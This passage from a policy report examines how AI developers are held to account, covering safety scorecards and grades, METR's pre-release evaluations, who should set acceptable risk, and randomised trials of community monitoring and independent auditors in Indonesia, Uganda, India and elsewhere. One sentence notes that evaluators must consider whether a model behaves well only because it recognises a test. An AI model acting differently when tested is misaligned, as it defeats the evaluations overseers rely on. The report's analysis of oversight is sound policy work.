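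In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions and applied stricter standards to some answers. They also scored companies that had not submitted a report. Adding three companies with 14 points each to ten companies with 58 would lower the average to 48 even if no company changed its behaviour. The fall to 40 is therefore an imprecise measure of how much disclosure declined. Some of the decline was real, however. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it had released its Llama 4 models without a technical report.

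The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, tries to grade safety directly. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts reads evidence on each company and marks the company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful systems. The institute then averages the marks into one letter grade.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
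|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba | not graded | not graded | D− |

Most grades rose, but the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and then raised it to 35, and the panel's members changed too. These changes may explain why Zhipu's grade fell and then recovered, since the company is unlikely to have become much more dangerous in seven months and then safer again in five. OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved in both later editions, which is better evidence of progress, though changes in how strictly the panel graded could still account for some of the improvement.

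The panel also depends partly on what companies say about themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that METR, Apollo and government institutes had tested its o3 model before release. Its response doesn't show whether OpenAI gave the testers enough time or acted on what they found. A company that ignores the survey may get a lower grade because the panel has less evidence to credit.

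A developer that openly describes a reckless practice can therefore score higher on transparency than a careful but secretive competitor. Disclosure still helps, because outsiders can object only to practices they know about. IBM's 95 points in 2025 are good evidence that extensive disclosure is possible, but they don't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's or Google's.

Scorecard researchers compare many companies and publish their reasoning, but they see little of what happens inside those companies. METR's embedded evaluators see far more, but have to leave much of it out of what they publish. Neither arrangement gives affected people a vote. Academics chose the questions for one index, and a campaigning organisation chose the indicators and reviewers for the other.

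### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

There are good reasons to keep much of this work among specialists. Details of how a company trains its models could help criminals or competitors, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Evaluators also have to consider whether a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test, which a randomly chosen citizen would struggle to judge from training records. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that even experts find it hard to build tests that measure what they intend. Public testing events let thousands of people look for faults in a model, but the participants don't see how the company built it.

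These reasons apply to finding out how large a risk is. As with the EU's technical standards, they apply much less to deciding whether to take it. Shareholders might accept a one in 1,000 chance that a new model shuts down hospitals across a country for a week, but a patient on dialysis might not.

METR's conclusion that a risk is "low" leaves the same question open. The response when a model crosses an early-warning threshold matters a great deal, and for now the company decides both the threshold and the response. A public panel, like the claimants' panel suggested earlier for benefits software, could help set both in advance without seeing any secrets. It might decide, for example, that a company whose model crosses the threshold must pause internal use of it until an outside evaluator has checked its safeguards. METR or another expert body would then report whether the model had crossed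 the threshold.

Public Citizen, Hugging Face or a trade union could not appoint itself to speak for everyone on a panel assessing the most capable AI models, and 50 randomly chosen people might defer to whichever expert spoke most confidently. Elected politicians have a stronger claim to speak for the public because voters can remove them, but they need enough evidence to question the experts. The Commons committee asked for that evidence, and Anthropic refused to provide it.

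Even a parliament represents only one country. A model trained in California can cause harm in Kenya, where people have no vote on the Californian law or the British committee, though Kenyan workers help prepare the data for such models. A state that licensed verification organisations could require them to take complaints from abroad, but no state has much incentive to give foreigners a say in what risks its companies may take.

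## What randomised trials show about community monitoring and independent auditors

The companies named in Gender Shades, the employers covered by New York's hiring law and the AI developers assessed by METR were not chosen at random, so it is hard to tell how much these audits achieved. A randomised trial would give a clearer answer, because random assignment makes the audited and unaudited groups alike on average in everything but the audit. Goyal and colleagues varied auditors' access in controlled experiments, but their auditors were simulated.

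Outside AI, researchers have run field trials on village roads, rural clinics, shared natural resources and factory pollution. These trials test two ideas behind many AI audits: that affected people can hold an organisation to account, and that auditors are more honest when the organisation they audit neither chooses nor pays them.

### Auditors and invitations in 608 Javanese villages

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested two remedies for theft from a national programme in Indonesia, which in 2003 was giving villages money to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost $8,875, and officials could steal from it by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid. Under the first remedy, some villages learned before construction that the government's audit agency would definitely inspect their project, compared with the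 usual chance of about 4%. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

In a separate lottery, some villages received 300 or 500 written invitations to each meeting at which project officials accounted for their spending. Javanese villagers consider it rude to turn up uninvited, and the village head normally decides whom to invite. About half of these villages also got anonymous comment forms, and a member of the research team summarised the replies at the meeting.

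To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material was in it, then collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. They also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel is lost even without theft. The table shows the percentage of reported spending they could not account for, first in villages without the remedy, then in villages with it.

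| Remedy | Main road costs | Wages | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7 → 19.2 | 31.2 → 23.1 | 24.0 → 16.2 |
| Invitations | 25.2 → 23.0 | 36.9 → 18.0 | 20.9 → 22.1 |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2 → 22.8 | 36.9 → 26.7 | 20.9 → 18.0 |

The audits reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, or about $700 on an average project. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the threat of an audit seems to have been enough to cause the reduction. But about a fifth of the money still went missing. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but most were lapses such as a missing receipt, which would not prove theft in court. Officials may also have found another way to profit, since relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages, though they may have been workers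 he trusted.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but their effect on missing spending was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weaker evidence against participation than it sounds, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5. The invitations could therefore have reduced missing spending about as much as the audits did.

Invitations did seem to reduce the theft of wages. A worker who discovers that officials billed for a day she worked unpaid can demand the money, while proving that gravel is missing gets a villager only a slightly better road, shared with everyone else. Olken found signs that villagers knew more about inflated material prices than about missing wages, so the invitations probably worked better against wage theft because villagers had more to gain from stopping it. However, the effect on wage theft is smaller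 and no longer statistically significant under a method that gives less weight to villages with extreme results.

The comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed them. Where neighbourhood leaders did it, they could give the forms to their supporters.

### Two trials of Ugandan clinics

In 2004 local non-profits in Uganda began holding meetings about rural clinics. Residents saw a report card on their clinic, discussed what they wanted to change, then met the staff and agreed on a plan with them. In *Power to the People*, Björkman and Svensson (2009) tested the programme at 50 clinics, half of which had the meetings. A year later, residents in the communities with meetings were monitoring their clinics more closely and using them more, staff seemed to be working harder, and about a third fewer young children were dying.

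This was a very large effect for a few meetings. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, reanalysed the data and confirmed that the programme had changed how staff behaved and how much people used the clinics. But 50 clinics is a small sample for measuring deaths, and striking effects found in small trials are often overestimates.

*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports on a much larger trial, with 187 clinics and 7,288 households, that copied the original programme as closely as possible. A consortium of civil society organisations ran the meetings and returned every six months to check on progress. After 20 months, the researchers found no effect on child deaths, on how much people used the clinics, or on whether residents monitored staff and put pressure on them.

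Care improved slightly. For example, clinics with the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, and patients were 2.3 points more likely to say that someone had clearly explained their diagnosis. Since residents had not put more pressure on the staff, the staff were probably responding to the report cards and meetings.

Raffler and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of pressure. Residents couldn't punish a nurse who stayed at home, and they couldn't tell whether a medicine cupboard was empty because staff had stolen from it or because a government delivery was late. When local officials, who can discipline staff, came to the meetings, the improvement in care nearly doubled. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, so other differences between the clinics may explain the larger improvement.

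The two trials also took place in different conditions. Uganda had 117 deaths of under-fives per 1,000 births when the first began and 59 when the second did, so better clinics had fewer deaths left to prevent. Raffler and colleagues compare six trials of similar programmes:

| Place and starting year | Child deaths per 1,000 births | More pressure from citizens | More use of clinics | Better care | Fewer child deaths |
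|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | no | no | no | not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | no | no | no | not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | no | no | yes | no |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | not reported | yes | not reported | unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | no | yes | no | yes |

(The entry for Uttar Pradesh is unclear because the paper's introduction reports an effect on child deaths and its own table reports none.)

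The pattern supports the view that these programmes save more lives where more children are dying. In the larger Ugandan trial, too, deaths fell in the communities that had started with the highest death rates. But the six trials, in five countries, differ in many other ways, and the first Ugandan result may have been too high. The evidence on pressure is more consistent, since only one of the five trials that measured it found an increase. In Sierra Leone, the meetings may have saved lives mainly by bringing more patients to the clinics.

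Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, also tried the Ugandan meetings without report cards at a separate group of clinics and found no improvement in care or health. Without figures, residents tended to complain about things the clinic could not change, such as a lack of government funding. The experiment was small, but it suggests that meetings achieve little if the people attending have no information about how the service is performing.

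### Forests and water in six countries

Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) coordinated six trials in which communities monitored forests or water supplies in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. EGAP, a network of political scientists, reports in its summary *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* that monitoring reduced the use of these resources and made users more knowledgeable and satisfied. The average effects were modest. The researchers had planned the trials together and combined all the results, so they could not pick out the successes afterwards.

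Monitoring was hardest to establish where people couldn't easily see the resource. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that few of the 80 communities chosen for the programme took it up, and uptake was especially low where people found it difficult to coordinate. By contrast, a programme in Peru sent Indigenous communities satellite alerts of suspected forest clearing, and trained and paid local people to investigate them. Forest loss fell by about half in the first year but by much less in the second.

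These communities had an advantage over patients in Uganda, who couldn't restock a clinic themselves, because people who share a forest can cut down fewer trees or confront a neighbour.

### Citizens who join official audits

India and the Philippines have combined the two approaches by involving citizens in official audits. A 2005 Indian law that guaranteed paid work to rural households also required village assemblies to audit the projects. These "social audits" were most developed in the state of Andhra Pradesh, where a body separate from the department that ran the scheme trained young people from workers' families to take the official records door to door. They asked whether people had done the work and received the pay listed, then read out their findings at a public hearing in front of officials.

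*Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery* (Afridi and Iversen, 2014) follows 300 village councils through repeated audits of projects under the employment law, MGNREGA. The audits uncovered many irregularities but did little to deter new ones. Losses from wage fraud fell modestly, while fraud involving materials, which is harder for villagers to detect, became more common. The invitations in Java showed the same difference between wages and materials. In India, officials had not recovered most of the missing money, and hardly any of those responsible lost their jobs or faced prosecution.

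This was not a randomised trial, and Afridi and Iversen had to rely on the audit reports for their data. Some of the reported increase in materials fraud may therefore be due to auditors getting better at finding it. But the lack of punishment is a plausible reason why the audits were a weak deterrent.

Since 2012, the Philippines' state auditor, the Commission on Audit, has put members of civil society groups on some of its audit teams through its Citizen Participatory Audit. These members get official access to records. They have interviewed people who use public services and checked whether roads exist at their documented locations.

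The commission chooses the projects, supervises the teams and issues the reports. Critics argue that this makes citizens its assistants. They are right about who has power, since citizens help gather the evidence but don't control the verdict. Even so, an assistant who can read the contracts may discover more than an independent campaigner who can't. It is hard to know how much the citizens add, because the commission didn't assign them to audits at random. The programme is also small compared with public spending. One of its first audits examined a flood-control project in Metro Manila, but in 2025 a national scandal broke out over flood defences that the government had paid for and contractors had never built.

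### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, many factories that could cause serious pollution must hire an outside auditor to measure it three times a year. Until 2015 the factory chose and paid the auditor, as companies that want a Fairwork certificate do. An audit cost factories about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than the cost of taking all the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

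Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of them followed new rules:

- A lottery assigned each factory an auditor.
- The auditor got a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
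- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit.

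Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The new rules reduced this gap by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors.

More accurate reports also led factories to cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). For organic waste in water, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre. Factories that discharged their water without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, so a typical one would still have been far above the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

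Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be threatened with severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average reduction is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the estimated reduction shrank by between a third and almost a half.

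The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses mattered. Paying auditors from a common pool might achieve little if companies could still choose them, and higher pay might not help if nobody checked the work.

Without such rules, auditors' concern for their reputation wasn't enough to prevent widespread false reporting in Gujarat, though Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even under the old system. They also cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

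Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can choose them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the trial researchers' own research centre. Factories still pay the fixed fee. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

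### Applying the results to AI

New York could copy most of the Gujarat system for its hiring law. The city could assign auditors to employers by lottery, charge a fixed fee and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the tests. The state comptroller's review of the city's checks has already shown that a second check can reveal a lot.

Assigning auditors by lottery would stop employers from choosing auditors whose methods suit them, but it would not affect employers that declare themselves exempt. Gujarat had a similar problem. About 30% of the factories in the trial filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not clearly change this.

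Independent auditing is harder to arrange for frontier AI because there are few developers and few organisations able to assess them. An assessor may also need months to understand how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields could stay with a client for longer than a year. AI developers could still pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the assessors and decide when to replace them.

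Pollution is also easier to judge than fairness. Auditors can measure fairness in conflicting ways, as Amsterdam's officials found. If a regulator paid AI auditors for agreeing with a second auditor, they might all choose the most common measure. The regulator would first have to specify the measure, and affected people could help choose it.

The regulator would then have to act on the results. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because they could lose their electricity, while those slightly above the limit had little reason to do so. If a benefits vendor loses its contract only when its software blocks more than 10% of honest claims, it has little reason to reduce the share from 4% to 2%. Smaller penalties that rise with the number of people harmed would give the vendor a reason to make that reduction.

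The wage results from Java and India suggest that affected people could help most by checking decisions about themselves. A claimant has a strong reason to check whether software wrongly stopped her payment, if the council tells her that software was involved and how to get the money back. She has much less reason to investigate whether the software treats lone parents worse than other claimants, so a charity or public body should pay someone to do that.

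Even small practical decisions carry a risk of capture. If a council lets its welfare office choose which claimants get a questionnaire about the software, the office can leave out those most likely to complain. An advice charity or a union could distribute the questionnaire instead, much as schools distributed the comment forms in Java.

All of these trials took place in low- and middle-income countries, and most concerned public services or shared resources that people could see for themselves. Claimants in Amsterdam or London have better access to courts and journalists than patients in rural Uganda, so pressure from them might achieve more. But they may not know that an algorithm has assessed them, which would make it harder to apply pressure.

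A randomised trial in AI would be feasible where many public bodies use the same product. If 200 councils used the same benefits software, a lottery could give half of them a panel of claimants with the power to demand a review. A second lottery could send independent auditors to half of the councils with a panel and half of those without. A year later, researchers could compare how many honest claims each group had stopped, to see whether the panels had reduced the number by more than the auditors could alone.
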